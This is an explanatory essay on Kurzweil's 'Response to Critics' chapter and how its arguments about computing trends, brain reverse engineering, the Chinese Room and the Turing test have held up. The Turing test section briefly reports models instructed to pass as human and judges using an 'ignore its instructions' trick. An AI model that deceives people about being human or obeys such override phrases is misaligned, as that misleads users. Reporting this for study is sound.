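# Kurzweil's "Response to Critics" in The Singularity Is Near, and how its arguments have aged

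## From the first reviews in 1999 to the chapter of 2005

Ray Kurzweil is an American computer scientist whose early inventions include machines that read print aloud and recognise speech. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecasts that computers will reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and far exceed it by the middle of the century. In chapter 9, "Response to Critics", he answers fourteen objections to that forecast. Most of them arose in disputes that followed his previous book on the subject, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he had published some of the replies before he wrote the chapter.

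### The forecast

Kurzweil starts from his "law of accelerating returns," the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and put them together by hand, but by 2005 they were designing new computers on existing ones. As computing gets cheaper, people also find more uses for it and firms spend more on research, so the rate of improvement itself goes up.

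Exponential growth is repeated multiplication by a constant. If $1,000 buys one unit of computing today and that amount doubles every two years, $1,000 will buy 32 units after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. In double exponential growth, the doubling time also shrinks. If the amount doubles five times in the first decade and ten times in the second, $1,000 will buy 32 units after ten years but 32,768 after twenty. Kurzweil thinks computing has grown like this. By his figures, its price-performance (how much computing a fixed sum buys) doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and about every year by 2000.

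No single technology keeps up that pace. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers reach the limits of what it can do. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over each time, and he counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

Kurzweil calculated his dates from these trends. He estimates that a functional simulation of one human brain, which reproduces what the brain's regions do but not every detail of every neuron, requires 10^16 calculations per second (cps). In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer to reach it by about 2020. He predicted software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text and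 tries to tell a machine from a person.

Kurzweil wanted a much larger margin for the Singularity, the period when machine intelligence so exceeds human intelligence that life is transformed. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 cps each total 10^26 cps. He projected that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much computing, and that the world would be spending about $10^12 a year on it, a billion times as much. One year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together, so he set the date at 2045.

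This calculation is about capacity, which Kurzweil agrees is not enough to make a machine intelligent. For the rest, he relies on reverse engineering the brain, which means working out how brain regions process information and then reproducing their methods in machines. Much of his dispute with his critics is about this reverse engineering.

### Where the objections came from

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". Searle was already famous for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Unusually for a hostile reviewer, he accepted for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil had said about the growth of computing power, but called it irrelevant to whether a machine is conscious. No benchmark could settle this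 objection, even if Kurzweil's forecast proved accurate.

Kurzweil complained in a letter that Searle had attacked a caricature, and said the book's main thesis was about reverse engineering the brain. The New York Review of Books published the letter on 20 May alongside Searle's reply. Searle listed five claims from the book, including that people will download their minds onto computers and gain a kind of immortality by keeping backups, and said Kurzweil had not disputed his reading of any of them.

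The 2005 chapter repeats whole passages of Kurzweil's letter almost word for word. One of the few changes is to the length of the program that the man in the Chinese Room has to follow, which drops from billions of pages to many millions. Kurzweil also repeats his charge that Searle's argument is circular, although Searle had denied this in 1999 and restated the argument to show why. The chapter's discussion of Searle is better read as Kurzweil's side of that earlier exchange than as a new reply.

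Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, added a second line of criticism in 2000 with "One Half a Manifesto", published on Edge, a website where scientists and other writers debate ideas. He attacked what he called cybernetic totalism, mainly by arguing that software does not improve as hardware does. In a postscript, written after he and Kurzweil spoke back to back at a technology event, he asked whether Kurzweil had picked data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether anyone could name a calculating device of 1901 with better price-performance than those of 2001.

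That is a fair answer for the cost of computing, which anyone can measure. It is a weaker defense of another of his graphs, which shows the great events of evolution and technology arriving ever faster, because someone has to choose which events count as great. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists by different compilers to address this problem, but the compilers could still share a bias toward recent events.

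Much of the 2001 essay also went into the chapter, with some revisions. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years, but in the chapter he shortened this to twenty.

The third source was a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), published by the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. It set Kurzweil against four critics: Searle; William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who argued from religion; Michael Denton, a biologist who argued from the wholeness of organisms; and Thomas Ray, a zoologist who had worked on evolution inside computers and doubted that digital machines could copy a brain. Kurzweil names Lanier or one of these four as an opponent for nine of the fourteen objections in the chapter.

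### The fourteen objections

Four of the objections are about whether the growth can happen at all, or whether software and reliability will keep up with it:

- Incredulity: changes as large as these are simply not believable.
- Malthus: exponential growth runs out of resources, as a population of animals does.
- Software: hardware improves exponentially but programs do not.
- Failure rates: computer systems break down alarmingly often as they become more complex.

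Seven are reasons for thinking that machines cannot have minds like ours:

- Analog processing: brains work with continuous quantities, and digital bits are too rigid to capture them.
- Complexity of neural processing: the fine detail of the brain is too intricate to model.
- Microtubules and quantum computing: consciousness depends on quantum computing in tiny structures inside neurons.
- The Church-Turing thesis: people can solve problems that no computer can solve.
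- Ontology: a computer that answers questions by following rules understands nothing.
- Theism: the human mind has a spiritual side that matter alone cannot account for.
- Holism: only living things can have the kind of organisation, with every part affecting every other, that intelligence needs.

The last three concern society:

- Lock-in: investment in old infrastructure keeps new technology out.
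- The rich-poor divide: the wealthy will gain advantages that everyone else goes without.
- Government regulation: the state will slow the technology down or stop it.

Kurzweil answers these varied criticisms with a few recurring arguments. He concedes to the Malthusian criticism that growth has a limit, but argues that the limit is too far off to matter. He tells several critics, especially Dembski, that they mistake the computers of their day for all possible machines. He accuses Searle and Dembski of assuming what they set out to prove. When a critic points to a principle the brain works on, such as analog signals, quantum effects or self-organisation, he replies that engineers can build machines that use it too.

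These answers differ in strength. The claim about distant limits includes numbers, so readers can check it against later events and better physics. The reply about today's machines is a good answer to anyone who says that intelligent machines are impossible, since a fault in a 2005 computer proves nothing about a computer in 2045. But it doesn't support any particular date. The reply that engineers can borrow the brain's principles doesn't either, because someone has to find those principles first, and the reply gives no way to tell how long that will take. A reader could accept nearly everything in the chapter and still think 2029 is far too early.

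### Incredulity, analog processing and failure rates

Kurzweil calls simple disbelief perhaps the most candid of the criticisms. His example is the chemist Richard Smalley, who dismissed the idea of tiny robots working in the human bloodstream as "silly". Kurzweil argues that scientists learn to be cautious about their current work and so underrate what several more generations of tools will do. He adds that people have resisted other ideas that threatened humanity's special status, such as those of Copernicus and Darwin.

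Critics often doubted the speed of the progress Kurzweil predicted. In remarks reproduced on the LifeArchitect website under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a Stanford conference in 2000 at which about 80% of several hundred AI experts agreed that machines would reach human level but thought it would take a hundred years.

A more pointed version of the objection is that forecasters have a poor record. Kurzweil replies by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the behavior of the gas as a whole. Similarly, he says, nobody can tell which company or wireless standard will win, but the overall price-performance of information technology follows a smooth curve.

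The comparison shows how disorderly parts can produce an orderly total, but not that technology works this way. Chip makers are far fewer than the molecules in a gas, and a war or a financial crisis can hit all of them at once. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, while Kurzweil infers his law from past data. Even if he could forecast the price of computing perfectly, he would still not know what people would manage to do with it. The objection is much less persuasive now that Elon Musk and others give earlier dates than Kurzweil's. However, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his sceptical 2005 review in *The Singularity has been postponed*, commenting that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

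Thomas Ray raised the objection from analog processing, charging Kurzweil and others with ignoring the special nature of the digital medium. A bit is either on or off, while the signals in a brain vary by degrees. Kurzweil replies that machines can be analog too. A transistor is by nature an analog device and becomes digital only when a circuit compares its output with a threshold, and the engineer Carver Mead had built silicon circuits modelled on those of mammalian brains. Kurzweil adds that digital machines can imitate analog ones to any desired precision, since each extra bit doubles the number of signal levels they can distinguish, from 256 with eight bits to 65,536 with sixteen.

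Ray had a partial reply, since he held that a metal computer could never copy a brain exactly. Tiny rounding errors grow in a chaotic system, so a digital copy would eventually drift from the original. Kurzweil answers that the copy only has to be close enough for its purpose, such as satisfying the judge in a Turing test. That seems right, because a brain is noisy and would not repeat itself exactly either. The leading AI models of 2026 run on digital chips, often with numbers of sixteen bits or fewer, so coarse digital steps have not proved to be the obstacle.

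Ray cited failures in satellites, space shuttles, the Pentium chip and computer operating systems. The largest programs of the time already had tens of millions of lines of code, and he doubted that anyone could manage hundreds of millions. Lanier also complained of crashes and security breaches. Kurzweil answers that the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care almost never malfunctions. He also says that human-level AI will not need billions of lines of code, because its designers will use self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, whose behaviour is learned rather than written rule by rule. He adds that all complex processes, including human intelligence, are imperfect.

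The aircraft and hospital examples show that complex software can be reliable when people pay for years of testing, but they are weak evidence about ordinary software, which was Lanier's complaint. Kurzweil also appeals to self-organizing methods, and writes with approval that such systems behave in ways their designers cannot predict. He hardly considers that this also makes them harder to check. Failures have not stopped programs from growing far beyond the size that worried Thomas Ray, but they still happen, sometimes on a huge scale. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

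### The chapter after 2005

Kurzweil was soon using the chapter to answer new critics. Kevin Shapiro, a neuroscience researcher, reviewed the book in the December 2005 issue of Commentary, and Kurzweil protested in a letter to the magazine that Shapiro was repeating objections the book had already stated and answered. Shapiro replied that Kurzweil offered so many bad arguments that no one had the time or expertise to refute them all.

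Kurzweil had cited the yearly doubling of data about the brain as a sign of progress. Shapiro answered that having twice as much data about how the brain looks does not mean understanding twice as well how it works, an objection the chapter does not settle. He did find one virtue in the predictions. They had dates, so people would be able to judge them in about 25 years.

In October 2009 Kurzweil discussed the criticisms again in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. He returned to the whole forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and kept both dates. He said in a Science Friday interview about the book that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but he saw no reason to change the prediction, and he was "sticking with" 2045 for the Singularity. By then he was defending his 2029 date against earlier forecasts. In a podcast conversation summarised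 in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he disagreed with Musk's forecast of 2026 and said that machines would not really convince people so soon.

He has held to this since. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he told an audience that by 2045 people will have fully merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold. In September 2026, the Hungarian article *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu) reported that he still stood by the forecast, with 2029 as the first milestone. That November, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described merging with machines as one more way in which humans expand how they think, but gave no dates.

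## Physical limits and the progress of software since 2005

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a growing population must eventually outrun its food supply. Kurzweil names the objection that resources are limited after him, and illustrates it with rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until the land could feed no more. He agrees that computing also has a limit, and in reply he estimates it.

### The ceiling set by physics

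One kilogram of matter contains about 10^25 atoms, and Kurzweil estimates that a computer made from it could store about 10^27 bits. If every bit can change state 10^15 times a second, this "cold" computer, as he calls it, performs 10^42 calculations per second, or 10^16 times his figure for all human brains together. Letting it run hot would make it up to 10^8 times faster.

Kurzweil's computer can stay cold only by using reversible logic. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so its output does not always determine its inputs. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit in this way must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards, which lets the circuit recover and reuse most of its energy. The computer would need fresh energy only to send out results and correct errors.

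Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, uses roughly 3.5 × 10^-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, about a hundred million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but still very large. Kurzweil was right that physics allows much more efficient chips, but twenty years later the industry has barely begun to pursue reversible computing as a way to build them. IEEE Spectrum reported in January 2025 that the start-up Vaire Computing was preparing a prototype to recover energy from an arithmetic circuit, and hoped to sell an AI processor in 2027.

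Kurzweil also expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on flat chips, to end by about 2022. Three-dimensional circuits built from molecules would then take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. The leading chips of 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but much of the gain for AI came from chips that do many simple calculations at once, using less precise numbers.

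### What a dollar buys

In 2005 Kurzweil thought that price-performance was doubling about every year. The research group Epoch AI has measured it for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, and found that a dollar bought about 49% more computing each year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Epoch AI had earlier looked at graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs, and found slower rates. Small differences in doubling time become enormous over twenty years:

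| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's figure for 2005 | 1 year | 1,048,576-fold |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 3,500-fold |
| Epoch AI, GPUs typical of AI research | 2.07 years | about 810-fold |
| Epoch AI, top GPUs | 2.95 years | about 110-fold |

In the book's appendix, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for one human brain, around 2023. In January 2023, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics card for home computers, at $799. It performs about 4 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13, or 1/200 of the forecast.

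Kurzweil never specified how precise a "calculation" must be, so the result depends on the number format used. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers to keep old and new hardware comparable, but notes that newer chips are often faster in less precise formats. With 8-bit numbers, which many AI models can use, the same card is about eight times faster and falls short of the forecast by a factor of 25. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, cards would reach the forecast level in about 2031 with 8-bit numbers and 2036 with 32-bit ones, roughly eight to thirteen years later than Kurzweil predicted.

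Raw speed can also understate progress. Jason Li of Epoch AI reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. Still, the measured trend does not support yearly doubling, let alone the shrinking doubling times that Kurzweil predicted.

Kurzweil derives those shrinking times from a simple model in the appendix. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources people devote to computing. He assumes that V = c₁W and that knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, so the percentage growth rate of W, and therefore of V, is proportional to N. If N grows exponentially, W and V grow double exponentially.

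The model implies that ten times the resources should make price-performance improve ten times as fast. Epoch AI's chip data allow a rough test. Quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, but price-performance improved only modestly faster than the roughly 40% a year Epoch had earlier estimated for AI research GPUs. New chips take years to design, so some of the effect may be still to come, but the acceleration so far is far less than fifteenfold.

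### What people spend

Total computing has grown much faster than price-performance because companies are spending more. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from larger budgets. Anthropic, for example, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

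The Malthusian objection applies to this kind of growth, though not to Kurzweil's kilogram of matter. Spending on AI chips was about $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it rose by 70% a year, it would exceed today's world economic output in about twelve years. Financing is already tightening. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that year. The nine-month doubling must slow long before anyone reaches a physical limit, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

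### Energy and sunlight

Kurzweil expected the world to need 30 trillion watts in 2030, and said that solar panels could supply all of it by capturing 0.03% of the sunlight that hits the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, since roughly 100,000 trillion watts reach the ground. Real panels convert only a fifth or a quarter of the light they receive, so they would have to cover several times that share of the surface, still a small fraction.

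Solar power has grown quickly toward Kurzweil's 30 trillion watts, but from a low base. It supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, or some 0.24 trillion watts on average. Growth of 30% a year, close to the recent rate, would bring that to about 0.4 trillion in 2026, little more than 1% of his figure. Nearly all of the growth has come from mass-produced silicon panels, without the nanoengineered panels and tiny fuel cells that he described.

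Computing takes a small share of the world's energy. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By July Epoch AI described the need as tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York State uses. The world uses energy of all kinds at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, so 20 gigawatts is a thousandth of the total. The difficulty is supplying the power locally, because a single large data center can draw as much as a city through a grid connection at one site.

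### Lanier and the tenfold problem

In "One Half a Manifesto", Lanier called software "brittle", meaning that small changes or unexpected events break it. He also complained that computers responded to a key press more slowly than they had fifteen years before. He thought Kurzweil was relying on a "deus ex machina", an unexplained event that would supply the missing software.

Kurzweil tells Lanier to try using an old computer, and compares two speech-recognition products. In 1985 a $5,000 package had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training on the user's voice and could not recognize continuous speech. In 2000 a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could recognize continuous speech. This answers the claim that software does not improve, but Lanier's main worry was whether programmers can change large systems without breaking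 them, and a better product is little evidence that they can.

Kurzweil's most impressive figure is for algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs use. Between 1945 and 1985, mathematicians cut the work needed to solve a standard physics equation, on a grid with 64 points along each side, by a factor of 300,000. That is an improvement of about 38% a year with no change in hardware. But such gains can run out, because any method must visit each grid point at least once, and by 1985 the best methods needed only a few dozen operations per point.

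Kurzweil estimates that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, which is about a tenfold gain over twenty years (2^(20/6)). Hardware that doubles every year improves a millionfold in the same period, but that does not enable programmers who are only ten times as productive to write a mind by hand. His reply therefore relies heavily on the brain, because if engineers can copy its methods, they do not have to invent them.

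### The plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil forecast that researchers would model several hundred regions of the brain within twenty years. He counted a couple of dozen that already had models, including parts of the hearing system modelled by the engineer Lloyd Watts.

Thomas Ray thought the brain too intricate for a modeller to separate its information processing from its life support. Blood brings the brain both oxygen and hormones that affect its signals, and the membrane that encloses a neuron also carries its impulses. Kurzweil replies that mathematics can describe all of this. Hormones, for instance, carry little information and act on very many connections at once, so a few numbers can represent them. He adds that a brain region can often be simpler to model than the neurons in it.

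He also argues from the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he thinks compression would leave 30 to 100 million bytes, of which perhaps two-thirds describe the brain. In Kurzweil's 2001 essay the figure was 23 million. A mature brain contains far more information than that, so most of the information must come from growth, chance and experience. On this view, engineers need to find only the compact design, and a learning process can fill in the rest.

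The biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this argument in August 2010, after reading press reports of a talk in which Kurzweil had used it. Myers objected that the genome mostly specifies proteins and is not a program for a brain. A brain emerges as those proteins interact, cells divide and signal to one another, and the embryo responds to its surroundings. Anyone starting from the sequence would have to work out all those interactions. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He used the figure only to measure the design's complexity, and expected researchers to learn the design by studying brains.

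That rules out the proposal Myers thought he was attacking, but part of his objection still holds. A compressed file is useless without the program that unpacks it. For the genome, that program is a living cell with all its chemistry, which the byte count leaves out. A short description can also be very hard to find, and knowing its length doesn't help much.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a broader case in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They described a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so their progress slows. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the argument as giving three possible sources of software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch.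 Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

Kurzweil replied the same month that they had mistaken the number of connections in the brain for the complexity of its design. The cortex repeats similar wiring patterns, and the genome is too small to specify a separate design for each part. He also pointed to IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* using knowledge it had drawn from about 200 million pages of ordinary text.

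Allen and Greaves have so far been closer to the truth about the brain. Kurzweil's twenty-year period ended in 2025 without anything like the set of working models he predicted. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 500 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume. Later that year, the Allen Institute, which Allen had founded, and Japanese colleagues simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer.

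A wiring map also falls far short of a working model. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and by 2025 nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. Shapiro's distinction between having data about the brain and understanding it still holds.

### Networks trained on data

AI advanced by building systems from scratch, the route that Allen and Greaves thought unpromising. Engineers take a large artificial neural network, set its connections at random, show it examples, and adjust the connections slightly after each error. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Engineers then train it on tasks where a person or a program scores its answers. The idea of artificial neurons came from biology, but nobody built today's language models by working out how each region of the brain operates.

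Kurzweil's record on this is mixed. Brain reverse engineering was his main plan, and it did not produce the current systems. But he also trusted self-organizing methods, and in the 2001 essay he said that copying the brain was not the only route to strong AI, by which he meant AI at or above human level. The genome argument now has a parallel in software. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT uses about 600 lines of code to train a small language model with 124 million learned numbers. Myers's point also has a parallel, because those 600 lines depend on a huge library of other software and a great deal of human writing.

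Kurzweil counted on hardware and treated better algorithms as a bonus, but algorithms have since improved faster than hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, compared with the 1.5-fold gain that Epoch AI measured for chips. Hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast, but better software has made up much of the difference.

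Tests of finished work show the same speed of progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, which forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours. Most of these tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check, so the figures are weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

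Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. To turn more code into useful software, people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users who want it. Lanier complained that it was hard to get dependable results from complex systems, and this evidence suggests that writing the code was only part of that difficulty.

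### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin had raised the economic version of this problem in his *Singularity draft review* (2005). He accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper and asked what people would do with it. If they did mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, computing would shrink as a share of the economy and growth elsewhere would continue as usual. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing.

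Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is e, total spending varies with the price P as P^(1−e). If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spending rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spending falls by 29%. Computing keeps a steady share of the economy only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be slightly above one.

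He suggested why it might stay there. In weather forecasting, each equal step in accuracy takes several times more computing than the last, so exponential growth in computing power yields only steady progress. Researchers at OpenAI found a similar pattern in language models in 2020, with prediction errors falling slowly and regularly as the computing used in training multiplies.

The spending boom is weak evidence for a high elasticity, because companies are buying chips for demand they expect in later years, and better models attract customers whatever the price. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process and customers pay for, was growing much faster than supply. Quiggin, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), pointed to signs that spending on tokens was levelling off. He thought it slightly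 more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they were, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centers.

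## Whether machines can understand and whether brains only compute

Better chips and software cannot answer Searle, who asks whether a machine that talks like a person understands anything.

### The Chinese Room

Searle published the argument in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols by shape and passes back the symbols the rules specify. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers.

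The person has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He relies on the premises that programs handle symbols purely by their form (syntax), that minds have thoughts with meaning (semantics), and that syntax alone does not give semantics.

Searle argues against "strong AI", by which he means the thesis that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Kurzweil uses the same phrase for AI at or above human level. Both could therefore be right, if a machine outperformed people at everything without understanding any of it.

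In The New York Review of Books, Searle accepted that engineers might build a conscious machine from a different chemistry, provided it had the brain's causal powers. He argued that a simulation of a brain lacks those powers, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach could not digest a pizza. Neural networks did not change his mind, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a network can.

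### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil's main answer is the systems reply. The man in the Chinese room is only the central processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil says that he himself understands English even though none of his neurons do.

Searle had already answered this in 1980. If the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, he contains the entire system but still doesn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist David Gelernter used a similar argument against Kurzweil at MIT, in an exchange transcribed in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). Gelernter said he could carry out any program himself, step by step, without creating a new consciousness.

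Defenders of the systems reply say that the man's head would then hold two systems, only one of which understands Chinese, much as a computer can run one operating system inside another. The reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, since what is true of the man need not be true of everything going on in him. But it gives no reason to think that either system understands Chinese.

Kurzweil also calls the argument a tautology, saying Searle assumes that the man, being "just a computer", understands nothing. Searle did use those words, in a version of the story about chess, but the argument does not depend on them. It starts from a man who knows no Chinese, which he could confirm in English. But Searle fails to prove his third premise, that no amount of syntax can produce meaning.

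In his best reply, Kurzweil takes a sentence in which Searle says that a computer only manipulates meaningless symbols, and replaces "computer" with "brain" and "symbols" with "neurotransmitter concentrations". The same argument would then show that brains understand nothing either. Searle can answer that neurotransmitters are more than symbols because they have physical effects. But he never says which of those effects produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

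In Kurzweil's own version of the Chinese Room, a man types questions on a mechanical typewriter whose linkages have been altered so that it prints the answers instead. This is obviously absurd, and Kurzweil thinks Searle's room is equally absurd, though less obviously so. He argues that either system would have to be as complex as a human brain to work, and then it would no longer be obvious that it understood nothing. He adds that the answers of a machine without understanding would soon reveal the lack, so Searle contradicts himself by supposing that such a machine answers perfectly.

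Here Kurzweil assumes what he needs to prove. Searle asks whether a system could answer perfectly without understanding, and Kurzweil rules that out from the start. He does make one testable claim, that only a machine as complex as a brain could talk convincingly.

### What language models change

Language models now converse fluently in Chinese, though nobody copied them from brains. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion learned numbers, about one for every 250 of the hundred trillion connections Kurzweil counts in a brain. A good conversation, at least a short one, evidently doesn't require complexity on the brain's scale.

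Searle's story fits these models well, since a person could in principle do their arithmetic by hand. Llama's numbers would fill about 100 million pages at 4,000 to a page. Producing one token takes roughly 800 billion steps of arithmetic, or 26,000 years at one step a second, so a hundred-token answer would take 2.6 million years. Kurzweil guessed well when he imagined a man spending millions of years on a program of many millions of pages.

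Researchers disagree about whether language models understand. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% thought that a model trained only on text could one day understand language in some non-trivial sense. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that current models already have beliefs and understanding.

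Experiments on the models' inner workings partly support the second camp. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's moves changed to match. In 2025 Anthropic asked its model Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that some of the same internal features were active in all three languages.

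So these systems do much more than look up answers in a table. If understanding means using an internal model of a subject to deal with new questions, they have some understanding. Searle could reply that these internal models are still only symbols related to other symbols, and no measurement so far would prove him wrong.

### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil treats the Turing test as the standard for human-level intelligence. Language models have passed a short version of it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online participants and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then guessed which one was the person. The researchers instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet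 culture.

| System | Instructed to play a character | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time, so ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could spot a weak machine. Yet they chose GPT-4.5 over real people. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they wrote something bizarre or used a trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions.

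The researchers also ran the Turing test with fifteen-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. In the same article, Bergen says the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. The models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make. Communications of the ACM reported that experts at a London meeting for the test's 75th anniversary called it a poor measure of today's AI.

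In the debate with Gelernter, Kurzweil said that a machine good at proving theorems would still fail the Turing test unless it mastered human emotion. He was right that judges would care about manner more than logic, but passing as human for five minutes took much less than he supposed.

His bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, sets a harder test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The judges may not use machine intelligence. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029.

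The stake in Kurzweil's bet is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), published after supporters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed. Kurzweil rejected that result, although it would have helped his case. The bet is still open, and by October 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 85% chance of winning, in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). A determined judge has far more time to try tricks in two hours than in five minutes, but today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4.5.

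### Who believes that machines are conscious

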